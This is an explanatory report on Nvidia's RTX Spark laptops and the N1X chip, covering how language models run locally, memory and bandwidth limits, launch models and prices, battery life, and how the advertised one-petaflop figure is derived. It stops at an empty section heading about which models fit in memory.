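# Nvidia's RTX Spark laptops and local AI

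## What are RTX Spark laptops, and what does running AI locally mean?

RTX Spark is a chip for Windows PCs from Nvidia, whose graphics processors dominate both PC gaming and the data centres where most AI runs. It combines an Arm processor, related to those in phones, with a graphics processor of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the two share up to 128 gigabytes of memory. Laptops with the chip, built by ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI, went on sale on October 16, 2026, according to CoRRiENTE's *NVIDIA「RTX Spark」搭載ノートPCがASUS・Dell・HP・Lenovo・Microsoft・MSIから発売* (2026). Nvidia also uses the name "RTX Spark" for the whole platform, and the chip's model name is N1X.

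*OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops* (Gibson, 2026) carried the launch announcement, in which Nvidia pitches the laptops to creators, developers and gamers. Nvidia has long catered to video editing, 3D rendering and games, but the AI part of the pitch is newer. At the unveiling in June, NVIDIA (2026) called these the first Windows PCs "purpose-built for personal agents", meaning software that carries out tasks for its owner, here with an AI model that runs inside the PC. In the same announcement, the company said a laptop can run a language model with 120 billion parameters. That is a strong claim for a portable computer because of the hardware needed to run a language model.

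### How a language model runs

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. The program that uses the weights is short by comparison. To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory and multiplies them, layer by layer, by numbers that represent the user's text.

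The program splits the text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-word reply therefore takes somewhat more than 500 rounds.

This work has two phases, which place heavy demands on different parts of the machine. In the first, called prompt processing, the model processes the question, the conversation so far and any attached documents while the user waits for the first word of the answer. All of those tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on many at once and use each weight it fetches from memory for a whole batch of tokens. The speed of this phase therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip can calculate.

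Token generation, the writing of the reply, has to go one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For every new token the chip fetches the weights from memory again and does very little arithmetic with each, so it spends much of its time waiting. What counts now is memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the chip can read from memory per second. A simple division gives the ceiling:

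tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth (GB per second) ÷ weights read per token (GB)

If a hypothetical machine reads 300 gigabytes per second and must read all of a model's 30 gigabytes of weights for each token, it can write at most ten tokens per second, however many calculations per second its maker advertises. Programmers can partly get around this limit with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) reports that this technique and other changes produced a speed-up of up to 1.9 times in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on PCs. That figure is for a desktop graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090.

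A model has to fit in memory before its speed matters. Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. At that size, Muse Glimmer, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters, fills about 60 gigabytes. Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding each weight to a number with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, Muse Glimmer needs about 15 gigabytes, plus a little more for scaling factors. The software stores one of these for each small block of weights because a four-bit number can take only sixteen values. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, but the model usually writes faster because the chip has less data to read for each token. Nvidia has released a four-bit version of Muse Glimmer to save memory and increase speed.

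The weights take up the most memory, but the program also saves intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. These results take up more memory as the text gets longer. Windows and the user's other programs need memory too.

On a PC with a separate graphics card, the card has its own memory, and a model too large to fit in it runs much more slowly. The Windows app for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, sets up a local model only on Nvidia cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. In an RTX Spark machine, the processor and the graphics processor share one pool, called unified memory. This lets the graphics processor run models far larger than an ordinary graphics card could hold, if the buyer has paid for a version with enough memory.

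A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights, called the active parameters, for each token. DeepSeek v4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, so it can write about as fast as a much smaller model. But the next token may need different weights, so all of them should be in memory. At four bits each, they take up roughly 142 gigabytes, which is more memory than any RTX Spark machine has. Nvidia lists the model for two linked DGX Sparks, its earlier Linux desktops for AI developers, which have 128 gigabytes each.

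Running a model locally requires access to its weights. Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek v4 Flash are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights of their flagship models on servers they control, so users can't run those models locally, however much memory their laptops have.

An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which might open a file, search a mailbox or run a command. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is complete or the program stops it. In Nvidia's example, Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the company Nous Research, sorts the messages in a cluttered inbox by urgency. It can split the job among several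 sub-agents that work in parallel.

Each round of an agent's loop adds text for the model to process, so an agent can use many more tokens than a chat, and prompt processing matters more. Georgi Gerganov, the founder of llama.cpp, highlighted the gain in "context processing" when he endorsed RTX Spark in Nvidia's June announcement.

### In a data centre or on the user's own machine

Most people use language models that run in a data centre. Their text travels over the internet to the provider's servers, which hold the model's weights in the memory of processors much larger than a laptop's, and the reply comes back token by token. The servers handle many requests at once, so reading the weights once can produce a token for each of dozens of customers. Providers typically charge software developers by the token and consumers by the month.

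With a local model, the user downloads the weights once, often as a file of many gigabytes, and the PC's own chip then does the computation. The household buys the chip upfront, doesn't share it with anyone else, and pays for the electricity it uses.

The most common reason given for running AI locally is privacy, followed by cost. Walker (2026), writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, says that local processing keeps code and files on the PC and avoids the per-token charges of cloud services. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026), describes "unmetered" AI and agents that handle long texts without sending them to the cloud. People also run AI locally so they can work offline. Once the weights are on the drive, the model needs no connection, though an agent still needs one to search the web or send an email.

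Walker limits both benefits to work that the PC does locally, but an agent on a laptop may use a model somewhere else. Yusuf Mehdi, an executive vice-president at Microsoft, described the plan for Windows in the October announcement as "hybrid intelligence", with AI that runs locally when that makes sense and uses the cloud when needed. Nvidia's software follows the same plan. Switchyard, available in Hermes Agent, sends everyday tasks to the model on the PC and harder ones to a model in the cloud. OpenShell lets the user set privacy rules for which questions stay on the machine, and it can disguise personal details in those that leave it. PAIR spreads the work over several computers on a home network, so the data may leave the laptop but stay within the house.

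So "local AI" can describe the agent program, the model or both. The privacy and cost arguments depend on where the model runs.

### From Taipei to the shops

Nvidia unveiled RTX Spark on June 1, 2026, at its GTC event in Taipei. Microsoft's companion post is dated May 31. The two companies said laptops and compact desktops would arrive "this fall" from the six manufacturers that later sold the first laptops, with Acer and Gigabyte to follow. They gave no prices.

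On September 3, at the IFA consumer electronics fair in Berlin, Nvidia narrowed the release date to October. Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026) reported two configurations of the N1X. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark PCs Packing 1 Petaflop Of Local AI*, found on Nvidia's product page that the smaller one has fewer processor and graphics cores and is for laptops only. Lilly could not tell whether it would arrive in October or later. The figures in Nvidia's publicity, such as the petaflop in that headline, are for the full version.

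Prices were still unannounced in Berlin. They came with the preorders on October 7, when *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (Roach, 2026) listed laptops from $2,599, with shipping to begin on October 16. Laptop shipments began on schedule. In September Nvidia had also given October as the date for the desktops, but the first ones, from ASUS, Dell and MSI, went on sale on November 18. Desktops from Acer, Gigabyte, HP and Microsoft were not yet available then.

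### Nvidia's return to PC processors

Nvidia has sold graphics processors for PCs for decades, but the Windows PCs that use them have nearly always had another company's main processor. The exception came in the early 2010s, when several tablets, including Microsoft's original Surface RT, used Nvidia's Tegra chips to run Windows RT, a version of Windows for Arm processors. Windows RT could not run ordinary desktop programs written for Intel and AMD chips, and it did not last. The Arm-based PCs of the Windows 10 and Windows 11 years all used Qualcomm processors, according to Ars Technica's *Nvidia RTX Spark comes to Windows PCs* (2026), so RTX Spark gives Windows on Arm a second supplier.

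Nvidia calls RTX Spark's main processor a Grace CPU, after its own line of data-centre processors, and says that MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, "collaborated" on the design. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) gives MediaTek a larger role. It describes RTX Spark as two pieces of silicon in one package. One is Nvidia's graphics processor, and the other, designed by MediaTek, holds the main processor and the connections to other devices. The processor cores are standard designs from Arm. If this description is right, RTX Spark differs from other Arm chips for Windows chiefly in having Nvidia's graphics processor and CUDA, the software platform through which most AI programs use Nvidia hardware.

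Nvidia has also committed to successors. A roadmap slide at the June keynote showed new chips in 2028 and 2030, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they would go into laptops, desktops and workstations. This may matter as much to software makers as the first chip does, because adapting a program to run natively on Arm takes work, and they would have little reason to do it for a platform with no second generation. HotHardware rates Nvidia highly for delivering on its plans but still sees obstacles: Intel-compatible processors dominate the PC, Windows on Arm still can't run some software, and memory chips are in short supply, which is a problem for a computer whose main attraction is how much memory it has.

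## Which laptops went on sale, and what do they cost?

The cheapest RTX Spark laptops cost $2,599.99 in the US at launch, and one with the full 128GB of memory cost about $5,900. The extra money mostly buys memory, which largely determines which AI models a laptop can run.

### The launch machines

In June, Manila Bulletin's *every confirmed nvidia rtx spark laptops announced at computex 2026* (2026) listed one laptop from each manufacturer: Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, Dell's XPS 16, HP's OmniBook X 14, Lenovo's Yoga Pro 9n, MSI's Prestige N16 Flip AI+ and ASUS's ProArt P16. The range also includes the smaller ASUS ProArt P14, the larger HP OmniBook Ultra 16 and the Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1, whose screen folds back for use as a tablet. The number in most of these names is the approximate screen size in inches.

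The N1X chip comes in two versions. *Preisübersicht*, Timm's price survey for the German site ComputerBase, lists the full version with 20 processor cores and 24GB to 128GB of memory. The smaller version has 18 processor cores, fewer graphics cores, and either 24GB or 32GB of memory, so anyone who wants more than 32GB has to buy the full chip. Timm writes that most manufacturers chose the full chip for their first laptops, but the cheapest models use the smaller one.

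Microsoft offers the widest choice. Its product page, *Surface Laptop Ultra*, lists five memory sizes (24, 32, 48, 64 and 128GB) and storage from 512GB to 2TB. The 24GB version comes with Windows 11 Home and the others with Windows 11 Pro, which adds management and security features for businesses. All have a 15-inch touchscreen.

The Surface weighs 4.5 pounds (2kg) and is 18mm thick, according to Barr (2026) in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review*, whereas in June the manufacturers' range was supposed to start at 3 pounds (1.4kg) and 14mm. Barr found the Surface nearly a pound heavier than several versions of Apple's 14-inch MacBook Pro. Before the launch, GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99* had named size as the main gain for gamers. The Surface is thinner than the Legion 5i, a Lenovo gaming laptop that Barr had recently reviewed, but slightly heavier.

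ASUS matches Microsoft's entry price with the ProArt P14, which has the same 18-core chip. The P14 has an OLED screen, in which each pixel produces its own light, while the Surface has a mini-LED screen, lit by many small lights behind the panel.

HP's June entry was the OmniBook X 14, but the OmniBook Ultra 16 reached reviewers first. *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review* (Killian, 2026) describes it as HP's first machine with the chip and praises its OLED screen, light body and build quality. The laptop starts at $3,199 with 32GB, and Killian's test machine cost $6,229.

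Lenovo's Yoga Pro 9n has a 15.3-inch touchscreen. Windows Central's *RTX Spark laptops are officially here* found two versions at Antonline, a US retailer, on launch day. The cheaper one cost $2,999.99, $300 less than a Surface with the same chip, memory and storage.

Dell's XPS 16, at $3,799, was the most expensive laptop in the preorder list in *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (Hunt, 2026). MSI's Prestige N16 Flip AI+ cost between €3,449 and €7,999 in Germany, so its top version was among the most expensive launch laptops.

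| Laptop | Screen | Version | US price at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 15-inch mini-LED | 18-core chip, 24GB memory, 512GB storage | $2,599.99 |
| ASUS ProArt P14 | 14-inch OLED | 18-core chip | $2,599.99 |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | 15.3-inch OLED | 18-core chip, 32GB memory, 1TB storage | $2,999.99 |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | 16-inch OLED | 32GB memory | $3,199 |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 15-inch mini-LED | 18-core chip, 32GB memory, 1TB storage | $3,299.99 |
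| Dell XPS 16 | 16-inch | Creator Edition | $3,799 |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | 15.3-inch | 20-core chip, 64GB memory, 2TB storage | $4,499.99 |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 15-inch mini-LED | 20-core chip, 128GB memory, 1TB storage | about $5,900 |

All six manufacturers were taking US preorders by October 9, most of them through the electronics chain Best Buy. When shipping began on October 16, Windows Central warned that some of Antonline's RTX Spark laptops were still available only for preorder and that others were out of stock.

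Supply was less consistent in other countries. Eight days before the launch, Timm found no shop in Germany offering the Dell and no price for it, although it was due on the same date as the rest. The Malaysian retailer EMARQUE's *RTX Spark Laptops* (2026) later listed the Surface, the MSI and both ASUS laptops as in stock, but the retailer ordered the two Lenovos from the manufacturer only after a customer had paid. HP had not yet set Malaysian prices, and Dell was selling the XPS 16 separately.

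### The entry price and the 128GB price

Some coverage gives a lower starting price of $2,399. AiSeek's *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops arrive with up to 128 GB* (2026), a news aggregator article, attributes that figure to Nvidia's blog but doesn't connect it to any particular laptop. The higher figure is the price of two laptops that people could order, the 24GB Surface and the ProArt P14. Roach, Hunt and GamesRadar+ all put the cheapest preorders at that price, as did Chiappetta's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (2026) the day before the launch.

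Five weeks later, TechRadar's November 21 review, *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra with the Nvidia RTX Spark chip*, listed the entry-level Surface at $2,537 on Amazon, a discount of about $63. The $2,399 price may be for a version that appeared after the preorder lists, or for a promotion, but $2,599.99 is the better guide to what a buyer had to pay.

For that price the Surface comes with 24GB of memory. The four-bit version of Muse Glimmer would leave only about 9GB for Windows and other programs. The laptop has 512GB of storage, which TechRadar called "rather paltry" for such an expensive machine, noting that Windows alone takes up around 100GB. Someone who wants to try several models will fill the rest quickly, since each download can be tens of gigabytes.

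Microsoft describes the Surface's drive as upgradeable, so buyers can replace it with a larger one later. They usually can't upgrade the memory after purchase, because these laptops use LPDDR5X, a low-power type that manufacturers normally solder to the circuit board.

Nvidia's most ambitious AI claim for the laptops, that they can run a model with 120 billion parameters, applies only to the expensive configurations. At four bits per weight, such a model takes up about 60GB, not counting intermediate results, which would leave almost nothing for Windows on a 64GB laptop. The next size Microsoft sells is 128GB, and Barr's test machine with that much memory cost about $5,900, more than twice the entry price.

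Much of that increase comes at the last steps. A 32GB Surface with 1TB of storage cost $3,299.99 at Antonline. Upgrading to 128GB with the same storage adds about $2,600, as much as an entry-level Surface. The buyer gets 96GB more memory and the full chip. If the whole difference is counted as the price of memory, each extra gigabyte costs about $27.

### Prices outside the US

The entry-level Surface cost €2,899 in Germany, according to Timm, or about €2,436 before 19% value-added tax. TechRadar gives £2,599 for Britain and AU$4,399 for Australia. The British price includes 20% tax, while the US price of $2,599 excludes sales tax.

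Microsoft's German price list also includes versions that differ only in memory or only in storage, so the price of each upgrade can be calculated. With the 18-core chip and 24GB of memory, going from 512GB to 1TB of storage added €500, raising the price from €2,899 to €3,399. Going from 24GB to 32GB of memory, with 1TB of storage, added another €360, or €45 per gigabyte including tax, for a total of €3,759. A buyer who needs both upgrades therefore pays almost 30% more than the advertised starting price without getting a faster chip.

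### The memory shortage

GamesRadar+ attributes the high prices partly to the 2026 shortage of memory chips. A few companies, chiefly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's working memory, and AI data centres are buying a large share of it. Phone and PC makers have to compete for the rest.

RTX Spark laptops are unusually exposed to this shortage because they need so much memory. They also use the same type of memory as many phones and Nvidia's Grace data-centre processors, so demand for cloud AI raises the laptops' cost.

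The shortage may also have affected which laptops went on sale. In June, *All 8 laptops launching with Nvidia RTX Spark this fall* (Tom's Guide) listed memory starting at 16GB, but the laptops in Timm's survey start at 24GB. A 16GB laptop would have been cheaper to build but of little use for the AI work Nvidia advertises.

It is unclear how much of the price is due to the shortage. Computer makers don't publish what they pay for memory, and they charged steep premiums for larger memory options long before 2026. Barr calls the price of the top Surface "Apple-like", and Apple is well known for such premiums. The price also includes the cost of the chip and the profit margins of Nvidia and the laptop makers.

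### Battery life

NVIDIA (2026) promised "all-day battery life" in June, and the launch announcement that Gibson carried in October repeated the phrase. Neither specified the number of hours or the type of work. Microsoft says the Surface lasts for up to 15 hours of video playback or up to 12 hours of web browsing.

Microsoft measured both in September on preproduction machines with the full graphics processor, 64GB of memory and 1TB of storage. In the first test, the laptop played a 1080p video file from its own drive until the battery ran out. In the second, it visited twelve popular websites in several open tabs. Wi-Fi was on, and Microsoft kept the default settings except for screen brightness, which it fixed at 150 nits. That is modest for a screen that can reach 2,000 nits in small areas of high-contrast video.

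These are light tasks, as a rough calculation shows. Airlines generally let passengers carry laptop batteries of up to 100 watt-hours without special approval, so manufacturers rarely use larger ones. To last 12 hours on 100 watt-hours, the whole laptop can draw only about 8 watts on average. Tom's Guide puts the chip's power limit at 80 watts, which would empty the same battery in 75 minutes even if nothing else drew power.

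Running a language model falls somewhere between these extremes. The chip may draw less than its maximum during token generation, but prompt processing, which agents do a lot of, keeps it busier. Microsoft's video and browsing figures are therefore a poor guide to how long an agent could run on battery.

Reviewers were less enthusiastic than the manufacturers. Hellard (2026) called the Surface's battery life "mediocre" in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI you devs*, and Killian used the same word for the HP's. TechRadar found the Surface's battery life "drastically shorter" than the MacBook Pro's. Barr, who used the Surface for more than a week, was more satisfied and listed enough battery life for a work day as one of its strengths. Chiappetta's verdict on the platform as a whole was "decent".

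These verdicts partly reflect different standards. TechRadar compared the Surface with Apple's laptops, while Barr gave the RTX Spark machines credit for not sacrificing battery life for speed. The Surface seems able to last a working day of ordinary use, but "all-day" is a generous description of the whole range. Even Microsoft recommends the ordinary Surface Laptop for "all-day battery life" and the Ultra for heavier work.

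### Performance on battery

Many powerful laptops slow down when unplugged. A gaming laptop with a separate graphics card can need well over 100 watts, which is more than its battery can comfortably supply, so the laptop reduces the power to its chips. RTX Spark's lower power limit should make that less necessary. According to the October announcement, users would be able to edit 8K video and render 3D scenes of up to 90GB "even when unplugged". A 90GB scene would need the 128GB version.

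In August, Microsoft ran 20 standard benchmarks on the Surface, on battery and again on mains power. The battery scores were between 95.6% and 101.0% of the plugged-in scores, averaging 99.6%. The results above 100% are probably normal variation between runs. Barr's review supports the general finding, listing strong performance on battery power among the Surface's advantages.

Microsoft obtained those scores on pre-release hardware in Windows' Best Performance mode, which favours speed over battery life. It measured the 12 and 15 hours of battery life at default settings, so a buyer can't expect nearly full speed for 12 hours. The benchmark average also doesn't measure how quickly the battery drained. On the Surface, a short export or a few questions to a local model should run about as fast on battery as plugged in. A job that keeps the chip busy for hours still needs a charger, and the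 included one supplies up to 140 watts.

### Heat and noise

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an 80-watt chip in a thin body needs effective cooling. Killian lists "cool and quiet operation" among the strengths of the OmniBook Ultra 16. The evidence for the Surface is less direct. Barr and TechRadar both complain about its weight and price, and Barr adds software bugs and TechRadar the battery, but neither review's summary of drawbacks mentions heat or fan noise.

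The HP result may not apply to the smallest laptops. A 16-inch body has more room than a 14-inch one for fans and metal to carry heat away, and each manufacturer designs its own cooling. However, the entry-level ProArt P14 has the smaller version of the chip, which has fewer cores to power.

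## How does the chip work, and what does one petaflop mean?

The petaflop in Nvidia's advertising is a thousand trillion calculations per second, a theoretical peak for the full version of the chip. The figure is for calculations on four-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of them because they involve zeros. Few language models allow this skipping. Without it, the peak is about 500 trillion calculations per second, and a thin laptop may lack the power or cooling to sustain even that.

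### The parts

Timm's *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* traces the design of the laptops' N1X chip to the GB10, which Nvidia put in its DGX Spark desktop in 2025. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote* (2026), Nvidia told journalists in June that the full N1X is "based on the same system", with hardware and software optimised for a different kind of machine. Studies of the GB10 are therefore a fair guide to the N1X's internal design.

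TechInsights' teardown, *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025), found the same division into two pieces of silicon that HotHardware describes in RTX Spark. It also found that the circuits that read and write memory are on the same piece as the main processor. StorageReview puts the total at 70 billion transistors, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC on a 3-nanometre process.

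The main processor of the full version has 20 cores. Ten are Arm's fast Cortex-X925 and ten are the smaller Cortex-A725, which use less power and suit background work. Nvidia's data-centre processors also carry the Grace name but use different cores, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* points out. When a language model is running, the main processor runs Windows and the agent program, while the graphics processor does the heavy arithmetic.

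The graphics processor has 6,144 CUDA cores, which are general-purpose arithmetic units, and a set of Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Running a language model consists mostly of such multiplications, so the Tensor Cores perform most of the computation. The one-petaflop figure refers to the speed of the Tensor Cores.

The chip also has a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit that runs small AI models on little power. Microsoft lists one in the Surface, and Notebookcheck reported an "Nvidia NPU" in a driver package. AllThings.How puts its speed above the 40 trillion operations per second that Microsoft requires for its Copilot+ PC label. According to AI Nexus Daily's *Nvidia's AI Hardware Comes to Windows in RTX Spark PCs* (2026), the NPU handles background features such as Recall, which keeps a searchable record of what has been on the screen, while language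 models and image generators run on the graphics processor. The NPU therefore has little to do with the agents Nvidia advertises.

### How data moves, and what unified memory changes

When someone starts a local model, the program loads the weights from the drive into the shared memory. The main processor turns the user's question into tokens and puts those in memory too. The graphics processor can then read the weights and the tokens without a second copy, because the two processors use the same memory addresses. It does the calculations and writes the results back, and the program picks the next token.

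In the GB10's layout, the memory circuits sit on the main processor's side, so everything the graphics processor reads has to cross between the two pieces of silicon. Nvidia calls this connection NVLink-C2C, for "chip to chip". It carries up to 600GB per second, roughly five times as much as the PCI Express 5.0 slot that connects a graphics card to a PC. That figure counts traffic in both directions, according to Android Authority's *NVIDIA RTX Spark explained*. If the two directions share it evenly, 300GB per second can flow each way, about as much as the memory can supply.

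A separate graphics card reads a model's weights very quickly once the PC has copied them into the card's own memory. A model that doesn't fit there runs slowly because the program has to leave part of it in the PC's main memory. Either the main processor handles that part, or the PC has to send the data through the card's slot repeatedly.

The laptop version of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070 has at most 12GB of its own memory. TweakPC's *Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (2026), a summary of the first German reviews, reports that the graphics processor can use up to 96GB on a 128GB RTX Spark machine and up to 48GB on a 64GB machine. Buyers can therefore expect to use about three quarters of the advertised memory for models.

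Sharing memory also reduces speed. A graphics card has its own memory, but in an RTX Spark machine, Windows, the browser and the model all use the same memory bandwidth.

### How fast is the memory?

StorageReview lists the memory bandwidth as 300GB per second and the speed of NVLink-C2C as 600GB per second. Some early coverage, including Notebookcheck's report on the announcement, gave the 600GB figure as the memory bandwidth. A contributor to *Spark CPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, explained that it is the speed of NVLink-C2C.

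NVIDIA's own specification table for RTX Spark has no bandwidth figure, but the type of memory gives a way to check. HotHardware describes a 256-bit connection, which moves 32 bytes at a time. CPU-Monkey's *NVIDIA N1X*, an unofficial database entry, lists LPDDR5X-9400 memory, which makes 9.4 billion transfers per second:

32 bytes × 9.4 billion transfers per second ≈ 301GB per second

The DGX Spark has the same 256-bit connection, but its memory makes about 8.5 billion transfers per second, which gives the 273GB per second that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia had already presented the GB10 with the faster memory at the Hot Chips conference in 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip SoC* (2025). The N1X's 10% advantage therefore probably comes from faster memory chips, not a new design.

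The best available figure for the full version's peak memory bandwidth is about 300GB per second, which real programs won't quite reach. The smaller version's bandwidth is less certain. Technical City's *NVIDIA N1X 40SM*, another unofficial entry, lists 273GB per second, but it also lists 128GB of memory, far more than any laptop with that chip has, so it is weak evidence.

### The configurations

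The two versions of the chip differ in processor cores, memory and graphics cores. The full, 20-core version has 6,144 graphics cores and the 18-core version has 5,120, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*. NVIDIA's table now lists up to 64GB of memory for the 18-core version. That may refer to a later model, since the launch laptops with this chip have at most 32GB.

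Some lists have three variants. The third is probably the desktop version, which is the full chip with a higher power limit. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *RTX Spark* (2026) mentions that readers might count it separately.

A smaller chip, the N1, has not appeared in any of the launch laptops. StorageReview spotted it in Nvidia's June keynote with a rating of 400 teraflops (trillion calculations per second). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's long awaited N1 N1X SoC specs leak ahead of Computex launch* had described an N1 with up to 12 processor cores and 2,560 graphics cores, based on leaked documents from 2024. The two reports are consistent, because 2,560 is about 42% of the larger chip's 6,144 graphics cores, and 42% of its one-petaflop rating is about 420 teraflops.

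Nvidia's product page puts "up to" in front of each headline figure, and a laptop with one of the petaflop, the 20 cores or the 128GB doesn't necessarily have the other two. A laptop with the full chip but only 24GB of memory could have a graphics processor as fast as the most expensive laptop's, but its memory could hold only small AI models. Nvidia gives no separate petaflop figure for the 18-core version. Scaling by the number of graphics cores, and assuming the same clock speed, gives about 830 teraflops.

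### Taking the petaflop apart

A "flop" is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. The chip's speed depends heavily on how many bits each number has. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data, so a Tensor Core can process more of them at once.

FP4 is a four-bit floating-point format. One bit holds the sign, and the other three can represent eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The scaling factor for each block of weights multiplies these sizes to fit the block's range. If a block's factor is 0.01, a weight of 0.037 becomes 3.7, which rounds to 4, and the chip treats the weight as 0.04.

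CPU-Monkey lists 1,000 trillion operations per second for FP4 and 500 trillion for eight-bit numbers. A model gets the FP4 speed only if the software calculates in FP4. Many programs store weights in four bits to save memory but convert them to numbers with more bits before multiplying, and these programs run at the lower rate.

The other condition is sparsity. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a chip can save time by skipping those multiplications. Nvidia's Tensor Cores can do this only when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, with half the weights in every small group equal to zero. The chip then skips that half and finishes in half the time, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them.

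Microsoft confirms in a footnote on the Surface that its performance claim is based on "theoretical FP4 TOPS using the sparsity feature" (TOPS are trillions of operations per second). Language models don't come with zeros in the pattern this feature requires. A developer has to set half of the weights to zero and usually train the model further to restore its accuracy, and few do this for the open-weight models they release. Mixture-of-experts models also leave out weights, but they skip whole sections of the model, and the sections they use still lack the required zeros.

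Tom's Hardware puts the GB10's FP4 peak without sparsity at about 500 teraflops and concludes that "the 1 PFLOP figure is mostly marketing". The N1X has the same number of graphics cores of the same generation and the same official rating, so its peak without sparsity is also about half that rating. By the same reasoning, the 18-core version peaks at a little over 400 teraflops without sparsity.

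That is still a lot of arithmetic for a laptop, and it helps most with prompt processing and image generation. Nearly all of it goes unused in token generation, because memory bandwidth of 300GB per second lets the chip read at most 600 billion four-bit weights each second. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the chip performs at most 1.2 trillion operations per second, about 0.24% of the 500 teraflops.

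### Power limits in a thin laptop

A chip's peak speed also depends on its clock rate, the number of steps it takes per second, and a faster clock needs more power. NVIDIA lists the desktop version at 140 watts and both laptop versions at 45 to 80 watts. Laptop makers set the power limit within that range according to how much heat their cooling can remove.

CPU-Monkey lists the graphics processor's top clock speed as 2.42 gigahertz. If the one-petaflop rating is based on roughly that speed, a laptop that can hold only 1.8 gigahertz during a long job has a peak of about 740 teraflops with sparsity and 370 without. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a single rating can't describe every laptop with the chip. Nvidia advertises the same "up to 1 petaflop" for the 140-watt DGX Spark and for laptops with little more than half that power.

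Lowering the power limit from 140 watts to 80 seems to reduce speed only modestly. According to Nvidia figures reported by Timm in *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mit Nvidia RTX Spark im Test*, the desktop version is up to 15% faster than the laptop version, although its power limit is 75% higher. Chips need a higher voltage to run at a faster clock, so the last bit of speed takes a disproportionate amount of power. A 45-watt laptop would lose more speed, but Nvidia hasn't published a figure for one.

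StorageReview expected these limits to make performance vary between laptops. It had found that DGX Sparks from different manufacturers performed almost identically, because they all used Nvidia's reference design. Laptop makers design their own cooling, so two laptops with the same chip and memory could perform noticeably differently on a long job. The difference should be smaller on short tasks, because a laptop takes time to heat up.

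### Next to the GB10 and the RTX 5070

| Chip | Graphics cores | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Power limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1X, full version | 6,144 | 24–128GB, shared | about 300 | 45–80W in laptops, 140W in desktops |
| N1X, smaller version | 5,120 | 24 or 32GB at launch, shared | unconfirmed | 45–80W |
| GB10 (DGX Spark) | 6,144 | 128GB, shared | 273 | 140W |
| GeForce RTX 5070, desktop | 6,144 | 12GB, its own | 672 | 250W |
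| GeForce RTX 5070, laptop | 4,608 | 8 or 12GB, its own | 384 | varies by laptop |

Notebookcheck called the N1X and the GB10 "practically identical on paper". The machines built around them differ more. The DGX Spark runs Linux and has a very fast network adapter for linking several machines. Nvidia left the adapter out of the RTX Spark laptops, which saves space, power and money but removes that way of combining two machines to run a larger model.

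The name "RTX 5070" covers two quite different products, and comparisons with the N1X often confuse them. Nvidia describes the N1X's graphics as being in the same class as the laptop RTX 5070, though it says results vary by task. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX* rates the laptop RTX 5070 at 798 trillion AI operations per second. On paper, the full N1X has about 25% more calculating speed than the laptop chip and 22% less bandwidth.

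The desktop RTX 5070 has as many graphics cores as the full N1X, but it reads its memory more than twice as fast and can draw 250 watts, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA N1X SoC as many cores as RTX 5070 GPU* notes. It also has 48MB of level-2 cache, a small, fast on-chip store, against 24MB in the GB10. The GB10 partly makes up for this with another 16MB of cache that the whole chip shares. The difference in cache matters less for language models than for games, because the weights take up many gigabytes and the chip has to fetch nearly all of them from main memory. The desktop card should generate text considerably faster with a model that fits in its 12GB of memory, but the N1X has the advantage with models too large for the card.

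## Which AI models fit in memory, and how fast could they run?

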